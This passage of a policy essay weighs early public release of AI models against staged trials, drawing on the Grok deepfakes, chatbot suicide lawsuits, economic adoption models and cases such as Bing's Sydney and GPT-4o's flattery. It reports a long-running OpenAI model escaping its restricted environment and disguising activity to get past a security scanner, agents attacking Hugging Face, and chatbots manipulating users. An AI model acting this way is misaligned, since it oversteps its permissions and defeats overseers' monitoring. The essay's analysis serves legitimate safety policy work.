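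The restrictions did little for people whose pictures were already circulating. According to Particle.news, CCDH reported that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of minors remained after X had acted.

Governments responded faster than they usually do. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations by late January. Malaysia also restricted Grok, and the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) records that some bans ended after new safety measures. Penalties have taken longer. Ofcom, the British regulator, can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, but it was still giving updates on its investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission had not finished its inquiry by early December.

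On 2 December 2026 an EU ban began to apply to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or make sexual images of people without their consent. Companies may not sell such systems in the EU, put them into service or use them there, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Kitson explains that providers must have adequate technical safeguards in place before they put a system on the market. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough", according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

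The ban therefore rules out learning from public use for this one kind of harm. Early reports raised doubts about its enforcement. The day after it took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new prohibition when it had not yet enforced the law that already applied to X.

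Someone who favours early public release can condemn the launch of Grok's image feature and still keep most of their position. The argument for early release is that public use reveals faults that tests miss, but almost any test would have revealed the fault in Grok's feature. The people harmed also had less choice than ordinary users, since a woman who never used Grok could still find an altered picture of herself on X.

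### Deaths and lawsuits

The deaths that led to the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI are much harder to assess. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which let people talk to chatbots that played characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbot had drawn him into a harmful relationship. Other families also sued. In November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 it and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court ruled in those cases on what caused the deaths.

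The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more lawsuits followed that November on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too eager to please and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

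The number of lawsuits has kept growing. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the eight other states sued in October. Tech Justice Law, a campaigning law group that had already brought a dozen cases with its partners, filed four more that month. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led him to believe someone with his character was bound to suffer. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, describes the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

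The claims about what caused the deaths and what OpenAI knew are so far allegations. The deaths are real, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the update flattered users too much. But among hundreds of millions of users, some will die by suicide whatever the company does. To find OpenAI responsible, a court would have to examine what ChatGPT wrote to a particular person, what that person did afterwards and what the company could have prevented.

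Other reporting gives some support to the claim that OpenAI hurried GPT-4o. Windows Central cites a 2024 report that the company sent out invitations to the model's launch party before its safety team ran the tests. An unnamed source said, "We basically failed at the process." This suggests that OpenAI put the launch date ahead of testing, but it doesn't show that longer testing would have caught the behaviour alleged in the lawsuits.

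A longer test might well have missed users' dependence on the chatbot, which can build up over weeks of private conversation, often in someone who was already unwell. No ethical trial would set out to cause it. OpenAI could have simulated long conversations with distressed users and asked psychologists to judge the replies, but it could not have learned from this how many people would confide in ChatGPT, or for how long. This is the one case here in which OpenAI probably learned something from public use that it could not have learned from private testing. Even so, a developer could have started with adults and watched closely for signs of dependence before giving teenagers access.

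OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the first of these suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states allege that some of the company's protections are easy to get around. The states' main charge is that OpenAI deceived people, particularly parents, by presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. If the states can prove this, the complaint about consent becomes much stronger, because people can't agree to a risk that the company has told them isn't there. Iowa also makes a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, so its suit covers harm from the company's experiments even when it has released nothing.

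OpenAI's defence in another case raises a difficulty for its own view of release. A woman has sued the company over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That may be right in law, and nobody can read every conversation on a service that size. But monitoring a hosted model is less useful if the company can know little about its dangerous users.

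### The cost of withholding, and Crawford's history

Holding a model back also harms people who did not agree to it. A chatbot that worsens one person's delusions may persuade another to see a doctor. People who would have benefited from an earlier release usually never learn what they missed, so they don't file lawsuits and no regulator counts them. The long US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which Grace described, shows how large that hidden harm can be.

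The strength of this reply depends on whether the developer can separate good uses from bad ones. X could have launched a photo editor that blocked requests to undress people, and almost nobody with an honest purpose would have lost anything. With a chatbot that lonely people confide in, the help and the danger come from much the same behaviour, so a restriction that protects some users is likely to make the chatbot less helpful to others.

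Supporters of early release can also appeal to history, since many technologies became safe only after people had used them. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, gives examples in The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*. The first cars had no seat belts or turn signals. Companies sold drugs without testing them. Technicians used X-ray machines without shielding, and many had to have their hands amputated. After each disaster, people worked out the cause and found a remedy. Crawford calls this a reliable path to safety, with the drawback that "people had to die before safety measures were put in place".

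Sometimes people could learn only by experimenting. In an essay on the invention of the aeroplane, The Roots of Progress describes how existing theory was often wrong, so the Wright brothers had to throw out the published aerodynamic tables, build their own wind tunnel and fly their machines to solve the problem of control. Orville Wright was badly hurt in a crash during an early demonstration, and his passenger died. Both men had chosen to get into the aircraft, whereas the people in Grok's pictures had not chosen to appear in them.

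Crawford's history moves from trial and error to the twentieth century, when people demanded more care in advance. Testing beforehand became normal for medicines and consumer products, builders had to meet codes, and restaurants had to pass inspections before they opened. Crawford thinks the change was rational because people who expect to live long lives have more to lose. The added danger of a new machine mattered less when cholera or a mine collapse could kill someone on any given day. In *Draft for comment*, he gives a second reason, that more powerful technology can do more damage when it goes wrong.

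This makes his history poor support for releasing first and fixing later. Societies did learn from accidents, but they then decided to avoid learning that way when they could. A supporter of early release would have to explain why AI should go back to the older method. There may be a good explanation for faults that only real use can reveal, but there isn't one for Grok's image feature.

Crawford does think the caution has gone too far in places. He says it has stunted nuclear power, delayed lifesaving treatments and stopped useful clinical trials. People also misuse safety arguments to keep competitors out, as some accused Anthropic of doing over open weights. People can also fear a technology before there is evidence of harm. In the 1820s, before any passenger locomotive service existed, one British commentator wanted Parliament to limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. Crawford says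 he wants to reform this culture of safety rather than abolish it.

He prefers the way companies in the United States have introduced driverless cars, cautiously and in increments. Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* describes this approach at Waymo, saying that engineers should first test a system in simulations that are as realistic as possible. Waymo then ran its cars in a few places, such as San Francisco, used what it learned there to improve the simulations, and gradually expanded. Pedestrians in San Francisco did not individually agree to share the streets with those cars, but Waymo needed permits from California's regulators before it could carry paying passengers without a driver. OpenAI needed no such permit to offer ChatGPT there.

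## Whether society learns more by using a technology or by waiting

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two ways of handling risk. Under trial and error, people accept small dangers to avoid or reduce large ones. Under trial without error, nobody may introduce a technology until its makers have solved the problems it will cause. Wildavsky thought the second rule would stop almost everything new, since nobody can know how something will turn out before it is first tried.

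Wildavsky (1979) first made the argument just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to a magazine, he argued that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. The first versions of a machine are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people find and fix the faults. With fewer trials, people have fewer mistakes to learn from, so more faults remain.

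Wildavsky said the choice was about how to balance anticipation, which means preventing harms before they occur, with resilience, the capacity to overcome them afterwards. A society that relied on resilience alone would have more emergencies than it could handle, so he did not want to leave everything to trial and error. He would have guarded in advance against the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealt with the rest as they came.

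People who try to anticipate a technology's dangers may prepare for the wrong one. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) recalls that the authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. The essay argues that doing nothing is also a decision, because it shapes how society develops, and it does not conclude that governments should wait for AI's harms to appear before making rules. Wildavsky similarly said that avoiding a risk is as much a choice as taking one. If both are right, neither early release nor delay is a neutral starting point, and someone has to compare them. Several economists have tried to do this with mathematical models, and their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about how people find out that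 a technology is harmful.

### If knowledge comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have seriously harmful uses, and they call the discovery of such uses a disaster. If a disaster happens, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of them cannot switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which may find it impossible to get rid of ChatGPT even after it has clearly harmed pupils' learning.

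In their main example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster is therefore mild evidence that the technology is safe. After 20 such years the chance has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent. A sector that waits can use this evidence without the risk of getting stuck with the technology. So the best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others gradually, speeding up as confidence grows.

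Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would cost a sector between one and five times its output and that half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

There are two reasons for the counterintuitive result that a better technology should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage if it turns out to be harmful, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses little by comparison. The result holds only when the potential damage is large. If the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

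The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations, and some of that delay has little to do with caution. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so adopting it early brings almost no benefit. Under their formula, the first sector waits about 18 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and about nine if it improves by 3.8 per cent. People already find AI useful, so the same caution would probably imply a shorter wait.

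Acemoglu and Lensman's most important assumption for AI release is that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without wide adoption. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach people something, but leave it for future work.

### If knowledge comes from use

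In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls the kind of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume "lab learning". He compares it with learning by doing, in which society discovers harm only when people use the technology. He accepts that private testing works well for medicines and building materials, but doubts that it works when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. For example, a school trial might show that AI makes pupils less motivated but miss the new ways of learning that they would find over several years.

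His economic model has two periods. In the first, a planner acting for society chooses what share of the possible use of AI to allow. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also does damage of 4 if AI turns out to be harmful. The planner counts a gain in the second period as worth 0.9 of the same gain in the first. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the share of use allowed in the first, so the planner is certain to discover the harm by allowing full use, has an even chance by allowing half, and learns nothing by allowing none.

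Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful and the planner can reverse adoption. Full adoption has an expected value of 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 in the first period. The planner then knows whether AI is harmful and keeps it only if it is safe, which adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, for a total of 0.92. A planner who waits learns nothing and faces the same odds later, so waiting is worth only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and full adoption at once is best.

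Now suppose adoption is irreversible. A planner who discovers harm must keep whatever share of use the first period allowed, and loses 3 (the damage of 4 minus the benefit of 1) for each unit of it. If x is that share, the total value is

0.18 + 0.74x − 0.54x²

The 0.18 is the value of waiting, and 0.74x is the value that early use adds through direct benefits and information. The last term is the expected loss from being stuck. It contains x twice because wider early use makes the planner more likely to discover harm and want to withdraw, and also increases the amount they can't withdraw. The best share is about 69 per cent, which is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full adoption and 0.18 for none. So when people can learn only from use, irreversibility is a reason to start smaller, but in this example it isn't a reason to wait.

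If adoption is irreversible, waiting becomes the best choice when study can replace use. If laboratory work alone has a 70 per cent chance of exposing harm where it exists, then out of 100 such technologies, 80 are safe, 14 are found to be harmful, and 6 are harmful but missed. A planner who waits for the results adopts 86 of them, for an average benefit of 0.86 and average damage of 0.06 × 4 = 0.24. The net benefit of 0.62 comes in the second period, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.62, or about 0.56, compared with 0.38 for irreversible adoption at once. If adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt while the laboratory work continues, because that is worth 0.76.

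The most striking result in favour of early release is that a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good should sometimes adopt it anyway, to find out whether it is harmful. When the chance of harm is 30 per cent, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period, because 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. If the planner can reverse adoption, the second period adds 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the whole plan is worth 0.43, while never adopting is worth nothing.

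This stops being true when the chance of harm is too high. Under Gans's expression for its value, full reversible adoption breaks even when that chance is (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), where b is the benefit, d the damage and δ the discount factor (the 0.9). Here that is about 39 per cent. The 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would wrongly raise the figure to 61 per cent. Its printed formula for the best irreversible share is also wrong, giving 94 per cent in the earlier example instead of 69.

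If adoption is irreversible, a 30 per cent chance of harm is too high for the planner to start. At 26 per cent, starting with about 47 per cent of use is barely worthwhile, although it loses a little on average in the first period. Pessimists therefore have some reason to experiment even when they can't undo the experiment, but only when the chance of harm falls in a narrow range.

### Trying it on a few people first

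Gans assumes that doubling the number of users doubles the chance of finding the harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow that a limited group may be enough. In their version, society learns the most from the first users and less from each additional one, until more users add nothing. A developer or regulator can then run a trial on part of the population and use the results to decide whether to release the product widely or withdraw it.

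This can overturn Gans's conclusion even when adoption is reversible. The table uses his values for benefit, damage and the discount factor, but assumes that a trial covering 5 per cent of use is certain to reveal any harm.

| Chance of harm | Can society reverse adoption? | Value of full adoption at once | Value of the trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | Yes | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 20 per cent | No | 0.38 | 0.70 |
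| 30 per cent | Yes | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| 30 per cent | No | −0.38 | 0.58 |

Full adoption is the best choice only in the first row, where people expect to gain from AI straight away and can withdraw it if they are wrong. In the other cases it is better to learn from a trial with 5 per cent of use than from full adoption, provided the trial is likely enough to expose any harm. In the third row, that means at least a 77 per cent chance. Supporters of staged release and of early public release disagree about whether a trial with a few hundred partners can be that reliable.

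Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman as saying that the only way to deal properly with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". They point to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its model Claude Mythos announced in April 2026, as an example of the kind of trial they have in mind. They report that when they first presented their work, people often found it implausible that a company would limit a release in order to learn about risks to society.

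They don't expect companies to do enough of this voluntarily. A developer counts mainly the harm it will have to pay for, whereas a planner counts harm to everyone. The developer may also underestimate how likely the harm is. In Gans's example with a 30 per cent chance of harm and no way to reverse adoption, immediate full adoption gives society an expected loss of 0.38. A company that kept all the benefit but paid for only half the damage would have an expected gain of 0.76.

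Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would help, but an optimistic developer expects to owe little and still releases too widely. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore want a regulator to decide whether a product can go straight to the public or needs a trial first, and to use the trial's results to decide on wide release. Financial regulators in more than 50 places already run similar trials, as do the authorities that oversee driverless cars.

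### A speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, include both kinds of learning in one economic model. Learning by doing means finding out about a technology by scaling it up, which includes developing it further and offering it to more people. Learning by waiting means finding out about it as time passes while the scale stays the same. Some harms can be discovered only through both. For example, the emotional dependence alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI may take weeks of conversation to develop, so neither a hundred million people using ChatGPT for a single day nor a year of study without users would reveal it.

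In their model, an AI firm decides at each date how far to scale up and can't scale back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it either bears less of the harm than society does or gets more of the gains. The regulator can use taxes, bans or limits, but doesn't know what the firm is learning privately or exactly how the firm's interests differ from society's.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period. The regulator raises the cap faster or slower as new information comes in. It bases the cap on how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. The firm may go slower without penalty.

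Their first theorem is that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee. Society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator had run the technology itself, whatever the firm learns privately and however its interests differ from society's in the ways the model allows. No policy can guarantee more, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. If the firm does know more and chooses to go slower than the cap, it sees some value in holding back. Society gains from that restraint too, since it has at least as much to fear from the harm as the firm does.

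The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its policy. A policy is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator never has a better one to switch to. If a policy is not time-consistent, a firm may act just to get the rules changed. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best guarantee against both unknown learning and unknown interests.

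Neither theorem implies that the limit should be low. A regulator with good reason to think a technology safe would set a high one, and a fixed waiting period for new models would be a cruder policy because it wouldn't change with the evidence. A policy that is best in the worst case may also do worse on average than a riskier one. The model also includes only one firm, so it leaves out the pressure from rivals that led Anthropic to loosen its safety promises in February 2026. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them to democratic debate. Amodei's plan for common limits on the pace of AI would face largely the same questions.

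They also think the 2023 call for a pause was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack did little economic damage, so it doesn't refute their view, but an adaptive limit should be lower after an event like this.

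Koh and Sanguanmoo add that going slowly helps people learn and also gives them time to reduce the danger, for example through safety research, vaccines or new laws. They say their results still hold when the regulator takes this into account.

### When a harm is hard to notice, very large or hard to stop

Gans's case for reversible adoption depends on people noticing the harm, surviving it and being able to end it. Changing the numbers in his formula shows how much each of these conditions matters.

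The worked example assumes that full use always reveals the harm, but full reversible adoption is worth less if people might not notice it. When the chance of harm is 20 per cent, its value falls steadily from 0.92 if people are certain to notice to 0.38 if they never do. Full irreversible adoption is also worth 0.38, because people who never notice the harm won't know to withdraw the technology. When the chance of harm is 30 per cent, full adoption is worthwhile only if people have at least a 47 per cent chance of noticing, which is hard to achieve where harms stay hidden in ordinary use.

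The size of the damage matters even more. If it rises from 4 to 40, full reversible adoption is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below about 5 per cent, rather than 39 per cent. The calculation would not apply to a harm that destroyed society's ability to respond, because the planner could never make the second decision. Gans says he is mainly concerned with harms that have recent precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. Cybersecurity threats looked more like a familiar risk in early 2024 than they have since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

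Some of the damage may continue even after a harmful product is withdrawn. X could restrict Grok's image feature, but it could not recall the pictures people had already copied. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, full adoption is not worthwhile if more than about 53 per cent of that adoption cannot be undone. At a 20 per cent chance, full adoption is worthwhile whatever the proportion, although the planner should start with less than full use if more than about 69 per cent would be permanent.

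The length of a period also matters, because the planner bears all the damage done before the second period begins. A developer that reads its records every day can respond within hours, while a government may need a year or more, as the British and European investigations of X show. The same release can therefore be a sensible experiment if the developer reliably acts on what it finds, but a bad one if everyone has to wait for the courts.

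### Hosted models and open weights

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work for general readers, distinguishes AI that people can "un-deploy" from cases where "the cat is out of the bag". Hosted models mostly belong to the first group. OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users too much, and Meta took down Galactica within three days. So Gans's argument supports releasing a hosted model early when the likely harms are moderate and the developer is watching for them and willing to act.

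But withdrawing one company's product does not necessarily reverse society's adoption of AI. If OpenAI shut down ChatGPT, most pupils who use it for homework would switch to a rival's chatbot. Gans's planner can stop all use at once, which no developer can do. A developer can therefore undo faults peculiar to its hosted model, such as a tendency to flatter, more easily than changes in how people study or work.

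Releasing open weights is close to the irreversible case. The developer also loses control over how many people use the model, so it can't choose the 69 per cent that would be best in the worked example. If it can only publish or wait, and the chance of harm is 20 per cent, publishing is better by 0.38 to 0.18 when study would teach it nothing. Waiting is better, by 0.56 to 0.38, when study has a 70 per cent chance of exposing the harm. OpenAI did a study of this kind when it tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before publishing the weights.

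A developer can also offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later if nothing goes wrong. In the same example, this approach would be worth 0.92, far more than publishing the weights immediately, if public use of the hosted version were certain to reveal any harm. In practice, hosted use would reveal less, because users can't remove a hosted model's safeguards as they could with a downloaded copy.

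Gans's own advice is more cautious than the argument for fast adoption that people may take from his model. In a newspaper commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) called for more small-scale experiments with AI while it is still possible to limit the damage, and for governments to look for ways to make adoption easier to reverse. A hospital that introduces an AI system could, for instance, keep its old procedures usable and its staff trained in them.

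## What real use revealed that testing had missed

Guerreiro and colleagues' argument for trying a model on a few people first holds only if the trial is likely to expose the harm. Supporters of early release doubt it will, and past releases give some evidence of whether they are right.

The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* reports that Dario Amodei told a conference in February 2023 that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people to discover some of what the model can do. While training GPT-3, OpenAI had been surprised to find the model could speak Italian and write Python code. It learned only after release, from a user's tweet, that GPT-3 could also build websites in JavaScript. Amodei worried that a company could make a model very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

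Anyone at OpenAI could probably have discovered the JavaScript ability in a few minutes if they had thought to ask. The public contributed the idea, which took only one person. But other faults are so rare that finding them by chance takes a huge number of conversations.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, testers who run 20,000 conversations have only about an 18 per cent chance of seeing it even once (1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^20,000). For a 95 per cent chance, they need about 300,000 conversations. As a rule of thumb, if a fault occurs on average once in n conversations, testers need about 3n conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give an example that fits this rule, in which 100,000 samples have a 95 per cent chance of including a fault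 that occurs about three times in 100,000.

A popular service can quickly accumulate enough conversations for a rare fault to appear. If it handles 100 million conversations a day and uses a new model for 1 per cent of them, the model has a million conversations a day. But somebody still has to notice the fault. If it occurs once in 100,000 conversations and users recognise and report only one occurrence in 50, the developer needs about 15 million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of receiving a report.

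| How often the fault appears | How the developer finds out | Conversations needed | Time at a 1 per cent rollout | Time at full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | It checks every conversation | 300,000 | About 7 hours | About 4 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | Users report one occurrence in 50 | 15 million | 15 days | Under 4 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | It checks every conversation | 30 million | 30 days | About 7 hours |
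| 1 in 10 million | Users report one occurrence in 50 | 1.5 billion | About 4 years | 15 days |

The bottom row is the strongest argument for full release, because four years is too long to wait for a bug report. But better monitoring can make up for a smaller release. A developer that reliably checks every conversation in a 1 per cent rollout learns about faults as fast as one that gives the model to half its users and waits for complaints. However, an automatic monitor mostly finds the kinds of fault its designers had in mind, so it can miss others that users would report.

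On average, it takes 50 occurrences of the fault to produce the first report, whatever the size of the release. That takes five days at a 1 per cent rollout and a little more than an hour at full release. A smaller release does reduce the number of people who encounter the fault after that report. If the developer needs two days to confirm and fix a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations, another 2,000 conversations will go wrong at full release, compared with 20 at a 1 per cent rollout.

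All these figures assume that faults occur at random and that test conversations resemble real ones, and often neither is true. A red team can find in an afternoon a fault that ordinary users would encounter once in a million chats. But testers who always stop after five questions will never find a fault that appears only after fifteen, however many chats they hold. Microsoft encountered this kind of fault with Bing.

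### Bing's "Sydney"

In early February 2023 Microsoft opened a new version of its search engine Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to people who had joined a waiting list. A week later Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) reported that it called itself Sydney, said it wanted to break its rules, declared its love for him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. The chatbot had also argued with other early users or threatened them.

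Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". *The new Bing & Edge*, the company's review of the first week, made much the same argument. By then Microsoft had noticed that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft thought most people wouldn't run into this, and 71 per cent of the ratings for Bing's answers were positive.

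About ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per chat and 50 a day. It announced the limits in a second post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, which said only about 1 per cent of chats had 50 or more messages. The fix was quick but crude, and many users soon asked Microsoft to bring back longer chats.

However, Microsoft had received a warning about eleven weeks before the launch. Fortune (2023) found a post of 23 November 2022 on the company's support forum. A Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had told the poster, a user in India, "you are irrelevant and doomed". Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, reported that another user there wanted the bot removed or completely fixed. A customer service representative replied by asking whether this was about Bing.

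Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, said after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He then conceded that his team seemed to have missed some complaints in its review. A Microsoft spokesperson told Bloomberg (2023) that Sydney was based on earlier models and that the company had used what it learned from them in the new Bing.

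A small release had already exposed this kind of fault, but the people responsible for the product didn't know. The earlier chatbot wasn't identical to the one Roose used, so the November complaint wasn't proof that the new version would behave badly, but it was a good reason to have someone spend an evening trying to provoke the new version before launch. The larger preview helped partly because its users included journalists, whose complaints were much harder to overlook than a forum post.

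Scott's claim about the lab therefore seems too strong. A paid tester can talk to a chatbot for two hours, just as a columnist can. Matsakis argued that the company's executives should have known that chatbots go wrong when users provoke them, since Microsoft had to take another bot offline in 2016 less than 24 hours after releasing it. It was harder to guess that people would want to spend two hours chatting with a search engine. Microsoft learned from its users that people would use Bing for social entertainment, which it said it had not fully envisioned.

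But Microsoft could have learned this from a modest number of chats. By its own figure, 1 per cent of chats had at least 50 messages, so 20,000 ordinary chats would include about 200 of that length. In a later post, Microsoft said internal testing would not typically find such long chats, and that this was why it was running a preview with a limited set of testers. That is a reason for a limited preview, but the company gave no reason to think that only a full public launch would have found the fault.

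### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o is a better case for full release, because the company had first tried the update on a small group of users and the trial had gone well. The new version reached all users on 25 April 2025. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two accounts. The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the testing in much more detail:

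- Standard sets of questions measured the model's maths, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good.
- Safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- Experienced staff talked to the model at length. Some said that it felt slightly off, though none of them specifically reported flattery.
- An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users, so that OpenAI could compare their ratings and habits with other people's. They seemed to like it.

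OpenAI's launch process did not include a test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at the company were studying related problems. OpenAI released the update, which had good scores, even though a few experts were uneasy about it. The company later called this decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI then watched early use and read feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

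The trial missed the flattery because of what OpenAI measured. People often enjoy flattery, so a flattering model can get better ratings than an honest one. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, and then relied partly on the same kind of rating to check the result. Sample size had little to do with it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even 1 per cent of them would have been 5 million people, and the flattery was so common that a group that size would have encountered it.

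A small release would probably have been enough to reveal the problem if OpenAI staff had read a few hundred of the trial users' conversations, or asked those users to describe the new version in their own words. The most useful warning before launch came from a handful of experts who had simply talked to the model. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. It promised to add tests for flattery, give hands-on testing more weight, and block launches over bad behaviour even when the numbers looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for people willing to give direct feedback.

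The results of OpenAI's smaller trial had misled it, but full release led it to correct its mistake within days. Someone who expects companies to keep choosing the wrong measurements could reasonably conclude that they need public use to catch their mistakes. OpenAI also said it now fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A test team could hardly have discovered that trend, but OpenAI could have seen it in people's use of the existing model, without releasing a flawed new one.

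### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's 2026 trial of a long-running model with its own staff shows how much a developer can learn without involving the public. In July OpenAI gave two examples of the behaviour that had led it to pause access.

In one incident, staff had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to post entries publicly, and spent about an hour finding a way out of the restricted environment meant to stop it. In the other, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised its activity and continued.

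OpenAI's existing safety tests had missed this behaviour partly because they suited models that work for shorter periods. Earlier models usually gave up and reported back when they reached the limits of a restricted environment. The company's controls also checked one action at a time, so they could allow every step of a plan that nobody would have approved as a whole.

OpenAI's staff found the faults and based their changes on them. They turned the incidents into new tests, and found that a model that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real work. They discovered that the model was forgetting instructions during long tasks, so they trained it to remember them. They also added a monitor that followed each task from start to finish and could pause it for the user to check. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, and had seen no serious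 evasion of the safeguards in that time.

OpenAI said it could identify the problems and pause access because the deployment was "limited and monitored", so the episode supports learning from use but not public release in itself. At least the first example wasn't ordinary use, since it happened during an internal evaluation of the model's abilities, when nobody was testing its safety. Earlier testing may have lacked long, realistic tasks more than it lacked a different group of users.

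OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's entry from the public contest, but other competitors had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries credited its method. The leak was harmless and even useful in this case, but OpenAI could not undo it.

A public release would surely have exposed other faults, because millions of customers would have set the model many tasks that OpenAI's staff never tried. But those customers would also have given the model access to their own files and accounts, and OpenAI would have had far more sessions to check while its monitor still assessed each action separately. It made sense to first fix the faults that a few employees had already found.

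### Inviting the public to attack

A developer can have the public test a model without releasing it. In a public red-teaming contest, anyone may try to break the model, usually for a prize, but they do it on a system the organisers run and under rules they set.

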